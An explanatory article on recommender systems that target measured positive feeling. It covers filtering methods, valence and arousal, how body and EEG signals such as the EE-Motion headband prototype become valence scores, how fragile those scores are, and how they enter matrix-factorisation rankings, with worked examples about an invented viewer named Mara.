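# Recommender systems that optimise for measured positive feeling: how they work and what can go wrong

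## What it means to recommend by measured feeling

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items (songs, videos, posts, products) for a particular person. Most recommender systems learn from what people say they like or from what they click. In a smaller line of research, sensors pick up signals from a person's body or face, software uses them to estimate how pleasant the person's state is, and the recommender picks whatever should raise that estimate. Complete systems of this kind exist mainly as research prototypes and simulations, but they share most of their components with ordinary recommenders.

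### What an ordinary recommender learns from

Netflix says the signals behind its recommendations include a member's viewing history and ratings, the habits of other members with similar tastes, facts about each title such as genre and actors, the time of day, the device, and how long the member watched a title. It says it does not use age or gender. New members can name a few favourites to get the system started, but their later viewing soon overrides those picks, and recent viewing counts for more than older viewing.

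That list contains two kinds of evidence. Ratings and named favourites are stated preferences, which are what a person says they want or like through a rating, survey answer or setting. Viewing history and watch time are engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, likes and time spent, from which a system infers preferences. Netflix switches between the two in its description without saying so. It says it estimates how likely a member is to "enjoy" a title, and later that it tunes its algorithms to predict "what you're most likely to watch". Watching is used here as a proxy for enjoyment, a measurable substitute for something nobody can measure directly.

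A system's target is the quantity its designers build it to maximise, as opposed to an input it merely uses. Companies often judge recommenders by engagement. Meta credited its AI models with a 24 percent rise in time spent on Instagram in early 2023, according to Scientific American's *How Recommendation Algorithms Work*.

Whatever its signals and target, the system also needs a way to use past evidence to choose items the person has not yet seen. Content-based filtering recommends items whose descriptions or keywords resemble those of items the person liked before. Collaborative filtering recommends items liked by people whose past choices or ratings resemble the person's own, and it can work without information about what the items contain.

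Scientific American explains the collaborative method with an imaginary service that has six films and five users. Each user's ratings form a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per film. The similarity of two users is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is calculated by multiplying the two users' ratings for each film, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. If one person gave two films 5 and 1, and another gave them 4 and 3, the cosine is (5 × 4 + 1 × 3) / (√26 × √25), or about 0.90. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way. The method's main weakness is missing data, since most people have rated very few films. Content-based filtering needs no ratings from other people, but it needs good descriptions of the films. Most services now combine the two methods.

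The labels "content-based" and "collaborative" are easy to confuse. "Keyword-based collaborative filtering" mixes the two methods, because keywords describe items and collaborative filtering compares people. The same article discusses a 2003 Amazon method under the heading of content-based recommendation, but that method is collaborative by the usual definition because it relies on other people's ratings, treating two products as similar when the same people rate them alike.

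### Affect, valence and arousal

Affect is the felt quality of a person's state. It includes emotions, which are brief responses to something in particular, and moods, which are more diffuse and last longer. Psychologists often describe affect with two numbers, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Arousal is how activated or calm it is, whether pleasant or not.

The standard map of these two dimensions comes from the psychologist James Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980). Russell argued that feelings form a circle, whereas most researchers who analysed mood questionnaires had concluded that they vary along six to twelve independent scales. In his circle, pleasure sits at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135°, displeasure at 180°, depression at 225°, sleepiness at 270° and relaxation at 315°. The horizontal axis is valence and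 the vertical axis is arousal.

To test the idea, Russell asked 36 students to arrange eight feeling words around a circle, with opposites facing each other and similar feelings close together. Ten students produced exactly the predicted order, and the median correlation between a student's arrangement and the prediction was 0.80. The students also sorted 28 emotion words into the eight categories, which gave each word its own position on the circle, with "happy" at 7.8°, "excited" at 48.6° and "astonished" at 69.8°.

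A feeling at angle θ on a circle of radius 1 has valence cos θ and arousal sin θ. Excitement, at 45°, has a valence of 0.71 and an arousal of 0.71, while relaxation, at −45°, has the same valence and an arousal of −0.71. A system that maximises valence alone therefore scores an excited person and a relaxed one equally, so a designer who wants users to be calm in the evening has to include arousal in the target.

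Russell's evidence came from how people sort words and, in a further study, from 343 people's reports of their current feelings. It supports the circle as an account of how people think about feelings and report them, but it does not show whether a sensor can find a person's place on the circle.

"Positive affect" is an ambiguous name for what these systems maximise. A later version of the circle turns the axes by 45 degrees, and there the term means feelings that are both pleasant and activated, typically excitement, but not plain happiness or contentment. LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024), in *There is no happiness in positive affect*, reviewed a random sample of 140 psychology articles and found that more than half of those relying on the rotated version had misread it. They recommend "positive valence" for pleasantness as such. A team that trained its system on a questionnaire built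 around the rotated axes would be rewarding excitement, perhaps without knowing it.

Felt valence is the pleasantness a person experiences. Measured valence is the number a system computes from sensor data to estimate felt valence. It is a proxy, just as watch time is, and a system can maximise only measured valence.

### Three uses of affect

Most recommenders that involve feelings do not maximise measured valence. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers and sorts the systems by the type of affective state involved, following a typology by the psychologist Klaus Scherer. Attitude-aware systems extract stable likes and dislikes from text such as product reviews. Emotion-aware systems model brief reactions to something specific, and mood-aware systems model longer states such as cheerfulness or melancholy. Hybrid systems combine several types.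 The survey counts serendipity among the hybrids because a happy surprise combines an emotion (surprise) with a favourable attitude towards the result.

Attitude-aware systems vastly outnumber the rest, so the typical "affective recommender" in the literature analyses reviews. It might infer from them that a shopper likes light laptops and hates poor batteries, which is closer to stated preference than to feeling in the sense used above. A minority of the surveyed work uses sensors to record skin conductance, heart activity, facial expressions or the brain's electrical activity, which is measured from the scalp by electroencephalography (EEG).

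Scherer's typology sorts by kind of state. It leaves open what the system does with the state, and there are three quite different possibilities.

A recommender can use affect as an input, for example by taking into account that a person seems tired while it pursues some other goal. One music recommender in the survey, by Yousefian Jazi and colleagues, summarises a listener's state in four numbers: how many keys they press, how long they hold each key, and the same two measures for the mouse. Whenever the listener picks a track, the system stores those numbers with a rating from one to five, which it infers from clicks, plays and downloads. Later it finds past moments with similar numbers and recommends the tracks that were rated highly then. The listener's state guides the choice, but the system still predicts a rating.

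Affect can also describe items, such as a cheerful song or a bleak film. Hasan and Bunescu report that Flow Moods, a feature of the streaming service Deezer, works this way. The listener picks one of six moods. Software trained on human curators' labels predicts each song's mood from its audio, and the system combines filtering by mood with collaborative filtering. The mood label describes the song, whatever the listener is feeling.

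Affect can also be the target, in which case the system recommends whatever raises measured valence. Only systems that use affect this way optimise for measured positive feeling.

In Hasan and Bunescu's general architecture, a system models the user's affective state, extracts affective features from the items, retrieves candidates by collaborative or content-based filtering, and then re-ranks them to favour those that fit the person's current state or long-term tendencies. The architecture has no separate stage for setting a target feeling, and fitting a person's state is different from improving it. A system that matches moods may recommend sad songs to someone who is sad, and that person may be glad of them.

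In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a system uses affect as an input to predict ratings or has measured valence as its target, because many systems offer upbeat films to people in low spirits. The difference is usually clear from what would count as a failure. Suppose a listener plays a mournful song and gives it five stars, but their measured valence drops. The system that predicts ratings has succeeded, while the one that targets valence has failed and will be less likely to play that song again.

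### Three films, three winners

An invented example shows how much the choice of target can change a recommendation. Mara wants a film for the evening, and there are three she has not seen. *Dead Orbit* is a thriller about a stranded space crew, *The Salt House* is a drama about a family after a shipwreck, and *Otter River* is a nature documentary. Mara's favourite films share five keywords: space, survival, engineering, rescue and family. Two other users, Ben and Chloe, have seen all three films. Based on past ratings, Ben's similarity to Mara is 0.9 and Chloe's is 0.6. Both wore sensors while they watched, so the system has each person's average measured valence for each film, on a scale from −1 to 1.

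| Film | Keywords shared | Ratings (Ben, Chloe) | Predicted rating for Mara | Measured valence (Ben, Chloe) | Predicted valence for Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dead Orbit* | 4 of 5 | 2, 4 | 2.8 | −0.4, 0.1 | −0.2 |
| *The Salt House* | 2 of 5 | 5, 4 | 4.6 | 0.0, 0.25 | 0.1 |
| *Otter River* | 1 of 5 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.6 |

Content-based filtering picks *Dead Orbit*, which shares four keywords with Mara's favourites. Collaborative filtering on ratings takes a weighted average in which Ben's ratings count for more than Chloe's. *The Salt House* scores highest of the three films, at (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 4) / 1.5 = 4.6. Ranking by predicted valence puts *Otter River* first, at (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 1.5 = 0.6. Ben and Chloe thought *The Salt House* was a much better film than *Otter River*, but it barely improved their mood while they watched. These calculations can't settle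 which of the two Mara should get, because that depends on values.

The predicted ratings and the predicted valences come from the same formula with the same weights, and only the numbers being averaged differ. Collaborative filtering can therefore use body signals as readily as star ratings. The similarity scores can also be calculated from body signals, so Ben might count as similar to Mara because his measured valence rose and fell during the same films as hers.

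Signal, matching method and target are thus separate choices that can be combined freely. A system could use Mara's heartbeat to predict how many stars she will give, in which case the signal is bodily but the target is a stated preference. It could also use only her clicks and still aim at valence, if somebody had already measured valence in enough viewers to train the prediction. It is therefore impossible to tell whether a service optimises for feeling just from whether it uses a wristband.

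The example also includes an unstated decision about when to measure feeling. The readings are averages taken during the film. *The Salt House* might leave Mara feeling better the next morning than *Otter River* would, but a system that stops measuring when the film ends would not detect that.

A single ranking is the simplest case. A system that makes recommendations to Mara all evening has to choose repeatedly, so it needs a policy, a rule for selecting the next recommendation from the data it has about her. If the system learns as it goes, it receives a number called the reward after each choice and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. When the reward is measured valence and the sensors stay on, the system and Mara form a closed loop in which the system measures her, makes a recommendation, measures her again and adjusts.

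### Choosing by mood without measuring it

Commercial services let people choose by mood, which can be mistaken for recommending by measured feeling. In November 2026 Netflix began testing AI Discover, a new tab in its television app, with a small group of US subscribers. Cobb (2026), in *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App*, reports that viewers pick a theme such as "Scare Me", "Family Movie Night" or "Quick Watches" and get a list of matching titles. They can narrow the theme, ask for "Something Different", or tell Netflix not to suggest a title again. According to WebWire's *Netflix launches AI-powered discovery trial*, some themes match how viewers want to feel, while others match who they are with or how much time they have.

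In AI Discover, the viewer names a mood, which is a stated preference and not a measured feeling. *Netflix launches new AI discover option to find what to watch* (Moss, 2026) quotes Netflix's announcement that the feature "responds to what members tell us in real time". *Netflix tests AI-powered content discovery on smart TVs* (Keys, 2026) reports that subscribers' engagement and feedback will help decide which tools Netflix keeps. The company does not judge the experiment by whether viewers' moods improve.

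The "Scare Me" theme would be the hardest for a valence-maximising system to satisfy. On Russell's circle, "afraid" lies in the upper left, where arousal is high and valence is negative. A viewer who picks this theme wants an hour or two of a feeling that most people would call unpleasant. AI Discover can act on the request as stated. A recommender that maximised measured valence minute by minute would steer the same viewer towards the otters, unless its sensors could detect the pleasure that some people take in being frightened.

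## How body signals become a valence score

A recommender that targets measured valence has to estimate it in stages, because no sensor records pleasantness directly. A sensor records something physical, such as the voltage on a person's forehead. Software removes traces of blinks, movement and bad contacts from the recording, then reduces it to a few features, which are summary numbers such as beats per minute. A model converts the features into an estimate of valence, and a final step rescales the estimate to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1.

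The model usually learns from self-reports. Researchers play people music or show them pictures, record their signals, and ask how pleasant they feel. Take an invented model with two features, the activity *b* of the muscle that lowers the brows and the activity *m* of the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth:

predicted valence = w₀ + w₁*b* + w₂*m*

Training finds the weights that make the predictions closest to people's answers, typically by minimising the sum of the squared differences. If the weights are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.5, someone with *b* = 0.5 and *m* = 1 gets a score of 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.4. Larger models use more features and more flexible formulas, but they still need people's answers for training. They also need signals that carry information about valence, and several of the easiest signals to record mostly reflect arousal.

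### Sweat and heartbeat

A skin conductance sensor runs a weak current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers or palm. Sweat conducts electricity, so the reading rises when the sweat glands are active. Researchers use either the general level or the number of brief rises per minute. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis, groups skin conductance with pupil dilation as signals that mainly follow arousal. A fright and a winning goal can both make the palms sweat, so the reading can't be used to tell them apart.

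Electrodes on the chest or a light sensor that detects each pulse of blood can measure heart rate. Heart rate variability is how much the time between beats fluctuates, and emotion researchers often isolate the part that rises and falls with breathing. The same meta-analysis lists heart rate among the signals that follow valence, but the largest body of laboratory evidence provides little support for this.

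*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies in which experimenters induced an emotion and recorded how the body changed from a baseline. It expressed each change as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation, so a value of 0.5 means a rise of half a standard deviation.

| Signal | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear |
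|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Heart rate variability | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.18 | 0.45 |
| Skin conductance level | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Skin conductance responses | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Breathing rate | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.91 |

Happiness and sadness have opposite valence, but they raised heart rate by almost the same amount. A recommender that treated a faster pulse as pleasure would score a sad listener about as highly as a happy one. Skin conductance responses also hardly differed between the two emotions, and none of the average changes in heart rate variability differed reliably from zero. The true effects may be even smaller. When Siegel and colleagues modelled severe publication bias, the average change across all signals shrank by 44 percent for happiness and 53 percent for sadness.

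The team also tested whether a pattern across many signals would work where single signals failed. They trained a classifier to identify which of six conditions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral) had produced a given pattern, and it was right 31.5 percent of the time. Always answering "anger" would have done about as well, because anger accounted for 76 of the 247 inductions in the meta-analysis, or 31 percent. Chance would be 16.7 percent only if the six conditions were equally common. The test was hard, though, because the classifier worked from study averages instead of individual people, and the team had to estimate more than half of the values. Most studies had recorded only a few of the signals.

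These results concern named emotions, not valence itself. Siegel and colleagues left out facial muscle recordings, partly because researchers generally think the two most commonly recorded muscles respond to pleasantness rather than to particular emotions. The face is therefore the obvious place to look for a valence signal.

### Faces

Facial electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the electrical activity of contracting muscles. The two usual sites are the corrugator supercilii, which lowers the brows, and the zygomaticus major, which raises the corners of the mouth. Activity in the brow muscle tends to accompany unpleasant feeling, and activity in the smiling muscle tends to accompany pleasant feeling. EMG also detects contractions too slight to see.

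The practical drawback of facial EMG is that people tolerate only a few electrodes on the face at a time, as Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found 123 papers that used facial EMG, and none had measured faces in everyday life.

A camera is much more practical for everyday use. Software finds the face in each frame and codes its movements using the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible muscle movements in which lowering the brows is unit 4 and pulling up the corners of the lips is unit 12. According to the same review, the best programs matched human coders more than 90 percent of the time on posed, well-lit faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 percent, and the score on a stricter measure that counts both missed movements and false alarms was below 0.65 on a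 scale from 0 to 1. Those figures are nine years old, and current software is presumably better. But even perfect coding of a smile would not show whether the person feels good.

The evidence on that question is weaker than most people would expect. The largest meta-analysis that Barrett and colleagues discuss covers 76 studies and 4,487 people. It compares how people's faces moved during an emotion with the expressions textbooks associate with it, such as a scowl for anger. The average correlation between the intensity of the expected expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31, so each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. The expected expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, that people scowl about a quarter of the time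 when they are angry. They also scowl when they are merely concentrating.

In an example the review gives from outside the laboratory, researchers filmed judo fighters who had just won a match and looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks, wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is widely seen as sincere. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced it. Interaction with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' self-reported happiness did.

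A camera in a living room could have the same problem. Mara, the film viewer from earlier, might laugh aloud at a comedy with friends and watch it alone with a still face, enjoying it just as much both times. Her measured valence would be lower when she watched alone. Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the person and the situation, though they do not conclude that faces carry no information. A camera pointed at one face captures little about the person or the situation.

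### How EE-Motion turns brain activity into a score

EEG electrodes pick up the tiny voltages that large groups of brain cells produce together. *EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype music recommender that runs in a web browser and turns these voltages into a valence score.

1. The listener puts on a Muse 2, a consumer headband with four electrodes. AF7 sits on the left of the forehead, AF8 on the right, and TP9 and TP10 near the ears. Each electrode delivers 256 readings a second over Bluetooth.
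2. The software keeps the latest 1,024 readings from each electrode, which is four seconds' worth.
3. An automatic check looks for channels that behave unlike the others. Someone can also inspect the traces by eye and reposition the headband.
4. A filter keeps frequencies from 1 to 40 Hz. The software then calculates the signal's power in three bands: theta (4–8 Hz), alpha (8–13 Hz) and beta (13–30 Hz).
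5. To smooth out short fluctuations, it averages each power over 20 successive measurements.
6. It calculates a valence index, log(alpha at AF8 / alpha at AF7), and an arousal index, which is the total beta power at the two forehead electrodes divided by their total alpha power.
7. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, squashes each index to a number between 0 and 1.

The listener's position on Russell's circle updates eight times a second. If the 20 measurements arrive at the same rate, each score reflects a little over six seconds of brain activity. That is short enough to track the listener's response over a song, but probably too long to pick out the reaction to a single chord. Neither index uses the electrodes near the ears.

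The valence index is a version of frontal alpha asymmetry, which EEG researchers have studied for decades. *Asymmetric hemisphere activation in tenderness* explains that alpha power falls when the brain area under the electrode becomes more active. More alpha on the right than on the left therefore suggests that the left side is more active, and one long-standing theory links left frontal activity to positive emotion.

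*Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood* also describes a rival theory, which associates the left side with the urge to approach something and the right side with the urge to withdraw. The two theories mostly make the same predictions, because people tend to approach what they like. They differ on anger, which is unpleasant but often drives people towards its object. If the approach theory is right, EE-Motion could give an angry listener a high valence score.

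EE-Motion also has no model trained on self-reports and instead applies one formula with fixed coefficients to everyone. Roccotelli and colleagues call the two indices physiological proxies, not validated emotion recognition. In their published tests, they measured how fast the system runs and how well it ranks songs, but did not compare the valence index with what listeners said they felt.

### What a loose electrode does

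Suppose Mara wears the headband while she listens to a song, and her smoothed alpha power is 12 at AF8 and 10 at AF7, in arbitrary units. With natural logarithms, her index is ln(12/10) = ln 1.2 = 0.18. EE-Motion's paper does not give the coefficients of its sigmoid, so take an invented one with a slope of 5:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−5 × index))

Mara's score is 0.71. Then the right electrode comes slightly loose, and the power it registers drops by 20 percent, from 12 to 9.6. The index becomes ln(9.6/10) = −0.04 and the score falls to 0.45. Her score has moved from the pleasant half of the scale to the unpleasant half, although her feelings haven't changed. Power depends on the square of the voltage, so a voltage drop of about 11 percent is enough to cause this.

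The error can also raise the score. If the left electrode loses 20 percent instead, the ratio becomes 12/8 and the score rises to 0.88, which matters once a system starts selecting for high scores.

The design protects against some faults. Because the index is a ratio, a loss of 20 percent at both electrodes cancels out and the score stays at 0.71. Smoothing limits the effect of brief faults, so if one of the 20 measurements is 20 percent too low, the score falls only to 0.70. A fault that lasts for the whole averaging period affects the score in full unless the quality check catches it. The check may well miss a 20 percent loss because it has only three other channels for comparison.

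The score also depends on the slope, a coefficient that the designers chose. With a slope of 1, the same loose electrode lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.49, and with a slope of 10, from 0.86 to 0.40. So a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that Mara is 71 percent happy, or that she is happier than someone who scores 0.65.

Consumer headbands make faults like this more likely. *How is a psychotherapeutic process like a psychedelic drug?*, which used a Muse S headband, describes the brand's repeat reliability as acceptable but notes that head movement and blinks make its readings vary more than those of medical-grade equipment. *Comparison of EEG Signal Spectral Characteristics Obtained with Consumer- and Research-Grade Devices* tested three wearables, including a Muse, against a laboratory amplifier with gel electrodes, and found that their readings did not match it perfectly. Alpha power from one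 of the other wearables, a pair of EEG headphones, had a correlation of 0.72 with the amplifier's at the temples but no significant correlation at the top of the head.

### Whether frontal asymmetry follows pleasantness

Even if the headband measured perfectly, the score would depend on the link between asymmetry and valence, for which there is evidence. *Frontal alpha asymmetry during emotion regulation in adults with lifetime major depression* cites experiments in which healthy people showed relatively more right frontal activity while watching clips of disasters, and calls this pattern a consistent marker of negative states. PsyPost's *Mobile EEG study finds positive emotions are more strongly processed* reports that Packheiser and colleagues, using portable equipment, also found asymmetries that depended on valence.

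Several other tests have found no significant effect on frontal asymmetry. In *Effects of Emotional Stimulations on the Online Operation*, people used a brain–computer interface while they heard pleasant sounds, unpleasant sounds, noise or silence, and their asymmetry did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.071). *Evaluating the reliability of relative frontal alpha asymmetry* (Bischoff, 2024) repeated a 2018 experiment in which people put both feet in painfully cold water, using a larger sample and adding a second one that included women. Cortisol, heart rate, blood pressure and people's own ratings all showed that the water was stressful, but asymmetry did not shift in either sample. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Emotional stress regulation*, records the overall outcome as mixed.

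Yang and Lan (2026) report the most direct test of an index like EE-Motion's in *An EEG-Guided Olfactory Interface*. They want to build a device that releases scents in response to a person's emotions, so they first checked whether a consumer headset could detect those emotions. They used pictures and short mental tasks to induce anxiety, depression, fear, anger, pleasure and sadness in 39 adults, and calculated asymmetry as the log of the ratio of right to left alpha power. Asymmetry did not differ significantly across the six states at either of two pairs of forehead electrodes (p = 0.90 and p = 0.81). It also did not separate pleasure from anxiety (p = 0.65), the comparison they had chosen in advance as their test of valence.

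None of these studies can rule out a small average effect. Yang and Lan, for instance, had complete data from only 33 people. But a recommender has to judge one person from a few seconds of data, so a difference that appears only after averaging dozens of people would be of little use to it.

EE-Motion's arousal index has somewhat better support. Yang and Lan found that the ratio of beta to alpha power, measured over the whole head, differed between emotions. The effect was small, at 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1, and may reflect how demanding the tasks were. Arousal is also easier to detect than valence from sweat and heartbeat.

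Asymmetry also differs between people for reasons that have little to do with the present moment. *Frontal and parietal EEG alpha asymmetry* cites studies that measured the same healthy people three weeks or a month apart and found correlations of 0.53 to 0.66, so a good part of the measure behaves like a stable trait. If Mara's ratio is 1.2 whenever she sits quietly, EE-Motion's fixed formula would give her 0.71 before the music starts.

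Psychologists long hoped that the stable part of frontal alpha asymmetry would reveal depression. In *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders*, Kołodziej, Magnuski and colleagues (2021) ran 270 versions of the analysis on data from five studies. Thirteen, just under 5 percent, gave a significant result, which is roughly what chance alone would produce at the usual threshold. They studied long-term illness rather than momentary pleasure, but their result is a reason for caution about older findings on asymmetry in general.

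### New people, personal calibration and combined sensors

A commercial recommender would have to work for people whose data wasn't used to train it, so Yang and Lan also tested their software on such people. They trained it to tell the six emotions apart using power readings from all 14 of the headset's electrodes. A random guess would be right 16.7 percent of the time.

| How the software was trained and tested | Accuracy |
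|---|---|
| Tested on new people, first method | 17.7% |
| Tested on new people, second method | 18.5% |
| Tested on new people, after adjusting for each person's typical readings | 23.1% |
| Trained and tested on the same person | 45.1% |

For a stranger, the software did barely better than guessing. The states it often confused with others included pleasure, which a valence-maximising system most needs to recognise.

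Defenders of these systems can point to the bottom half of the table, where accuracy rose considerably once the software had data from the person being measured. People's signals differ so much that one formula for everybody was unlikely to work. Calibration would solve Mara's problem with her resting ratio, for example. Subtracting her usual index of 0.18 from each reading would put her score at 0.50 when she sits quietly, so only departures from her baseline would change it. Yang and Lan recommend a short calibration for each user, and suggest that a system should do nothing when its confidence is low.

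The 45.1 percent is probably too high, however. Each person experienced each emotion in a single block of about 30 seconds, and Yang and Lan cut those blocks into four-second pieces, using some for training and others for testing. The software could have scored well by recognising the block, perhaps from a slight drift in the electrodes, rather than the emotion. Yang and Lan therefore describe the figure as an upper bound. A fairer test would use recordings from one day for training and from another for testing. They also recorded only in a laboratory and did not test the effects of noise or movement, so the results could be worse on a sofa or a bus.

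The other defence is to combine sensors. *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a 2026 review, notes that many headbands now include motion and pulse sensors, which help software recognise faulty stretches of EEG. Combining signals may also reveal more about the feeling itself. In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, researchers analysed several body signals together while people watched emotional film clips, and found that certain patterns appeared more often during some emotions than others. The participants were all healthy older adults, and they all saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue or timing may explain part of the result.

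Motion sensors should help with the loose electrode, but adding more signals is less certain to help with valence. If sweat, pupil size and pulse all mostly follow arousal, combining them mainly improves the estimate of arousal. A better estimate of valence requires a signal that carries information about pleasantness. The best candidate is facial EMG, but its sensors are the hardest to wear every day.

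### Why the sensor cannot replace asking

A sensor can record a rise in skin conductance without human judgement, but someone has to decide what the rise means. To test whether a signal tracks a feeling, researchers must already know when the feeling is present, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that no bodily or brain measure can yet establish that independently. Researchers therefore ask participants what they feel, ask observers to judge, or assume that a stimulus has its intended effect. Self-report is the most common of these methods in research on faces.

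People's reports of their own feelings are an imperfect measure. People have to translate feelings into words, they sometimes fail to notice what they feel, and some find it very hard to describe emotions, a condition called alexithymia. A model trained on these reports learns to reproduce their flaws.

Leaving the participants' answers out doesn't avoid the problem. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* describes the usual way to build an emotion classifier. Scientists choose a set of emotions, pick clips or music that should evoke them, and train software to find the matching patterns. Yang and Lan collected ratings from their participants but followed this procedure, training the software on the emotion that each block was meant to induce. If the "pleasure" pictures bored someone, the software learned to label that person's boredom as pleasure.

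EE-Motion has no training stage, but the same problem arises earlier, in the experiments used to justify treating asymmetry as valence. Those experiments relied on self-reports or on stimuli that someone had judged to be pleasant.

Suppose a system trained on self-reports gives Mara a score of 0.45 while she says she feels wonderful. The score predicts what she would say if asked, so her actual answer is better evidence unless there is a particular reason to doubt it, such as politeness or a careless tap on the screen.

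Valence sensors might eventually correct people's judgements of how they feel, much as thermometers corrected their judgements of temperature. Thermometers began as a way of tracking what people felt, but they later showed that a cellar that feels warm in winter and cool in summer can be at the same temperature all year. People came to trust them because different kinds of thermometer gave matching readings and physicists developed a theory of what temperature is. Current measures of valence often give conflicting results, and there is no accepted theory of which physical quantity pleasantness would be. The Symmetry Theory of Valence, a conjecture associated with the Qualia Research Institute, proposes that an experience is pleasant to the degree that its mathematical description is symmetrical, but it remains untested.

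For now, a sensor's main advantage is that it can estimate people's moods continuously without interrupting them for a rating, such as every ten seconds during a film. Mara could rate her mood after every tenth song, and the system could estimate it during the other nine. Her ratings would also show whether the estimates still match what she feels or have gone wrong, for example because an electrode came loose.

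## How the valence score enters the ranking

A valence score records how someone seemed to feel during a film or song. To recommend something new, the system has to predict the score for items the person hasn't tried. The usual approach starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each item. An ordinary recommender fills the cells with ratings, while one that targets measured valence uses the person's average valence during the item. Most of the cells are empty, so the system has to estimate their values.

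### Filling the gaps in the table

Suppose Mara, from the earlier three-film example, has since watched *Otter River* and *Dead Orbit* with a headband on. Her valence during the thriller was much higher than expected from Ben's and Chloe's readings. The service has also added *Night Ferry*, a suspense film that Ben and Chloe have seen and Mara has not.

| Measured valence | *Otter River* | *Dead Orbit* | *The Salt House* | *Night Ferry* |
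|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Chloe | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Mara | 0.40 | 0.60 | ? | ? |

A common method called matrix factorisation gives every person and every film a short list of numbers, or vector. As *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) explains, the system then predicts a missing score from the inner product of the two vectors, also known as the dot product. With two numbers in each vector, that is

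predicted valence = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

where the *p*s belong to the person and the *q*s to the film. Nobody tells the system what the numbers stand for. It starts with random values and adjusts them until the predictions fit the cells that already have readings, usually by minimising

Σ (v − p₁q₁ − p₂q₂)² + λ × (the sum of all the squared *p*s and *q*s)

Here *v* is a measured valence, and the first sum covers only the filled cells. The second part penalises large numbers to reduce overfitting to a small set of readings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the following vectors reproduce all ten readings to two decimal places.

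| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Chloe | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Mara | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| *Otter River* | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| *Dead Orbit* | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| *The Salt House* | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| *Night Ferry* | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A person looking at the films might interpret the first number as gentleness and the second as suspense. Mara's predicted valence is 0.4 × 0.29 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.33 for *The Salt House* and 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.56 for *Night Ferry*, so the system recommends *Night Ferry*. The weighted average from the earlier example would have ranked *The Salt House* first, with 0.10 against −0.04 for *Night Ferry*, because it uses Ben's dislike of suspense as evidence about Mara.

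Mara has only two readings, so an error in either one directly changes her vector. If a loose electrode inflated her score for *Dead Orbit* and the true score was 0, predictions based on the true score would be 0.12 for *The Salt House* and 0.08 for *Night Ferry*, which reverses their order. A constant error does less harm because many systems add an offset for each person and each item to the formula. If Mara's headband always reads 0.2 too high, her offset can absorb the error and leave the order of her films unchanged.

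### From a few sensor wearers to everyone else

Someone who has never worn a sensor has an empty row, so the factorisation can't give that person a vector from valence data alone. The simplest solution is to use the average response of people who did wear sensors or reported their feelings. In *Video-Time Priors for EEG-fNIRS Emotion Regression on Familiar Videos*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such an average predicts new viewers' ratings. Twenty-four people watched 15 videos and gave valence ratings for every second, on a scale from 1 to 255. The team then predicted the ratings of four new viewers of the same videos. It also recorded the new viewers' brain activity with EEG and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain.

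| Basis for the prediction | Average error in valence |
|---|---|
| One fixed guess for every moment | 47.5 |
| The new viewer's brain signals | 45.3 |
| Which video is playing | 32.6 |
| Which video is playing, and which second | 25.3 |
| The video, the second and the brain signals | 25.2 |

Earlier viewers' ratings cut the error almost in half, and the new viewer's own brain signals then lowered it by about 0.1. Four people is a very small sample, but a test that held out some of the original 24 at a time gave a similar result. Kong and colleagues tried only one way of modelling the brain signals, so a better model might extract more information from them. They also didn't test videos that nobody had rated.

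For a popular film, then, a service might get a useful estimate by averaging measurements from a few dozen volunteers, without measuring anyone else. But that average is the same for every customer, so the service would recommend the same films to Ben and Mara. To personalise the estimate, the service could give more weight to volunteers whose ratings or viewing habits resemble the customer's, as in the first prediction of Mara's valence.

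A service could also train a model to predict the volunteers' valence from data it has about everyone, such as watch time and likes. *EEG-SVRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a small labelled EEG dataset with a much larger unlabelled one for a broader base of users. No large service is known to train such a model on body-sensor data, but some already train them on survey answers.

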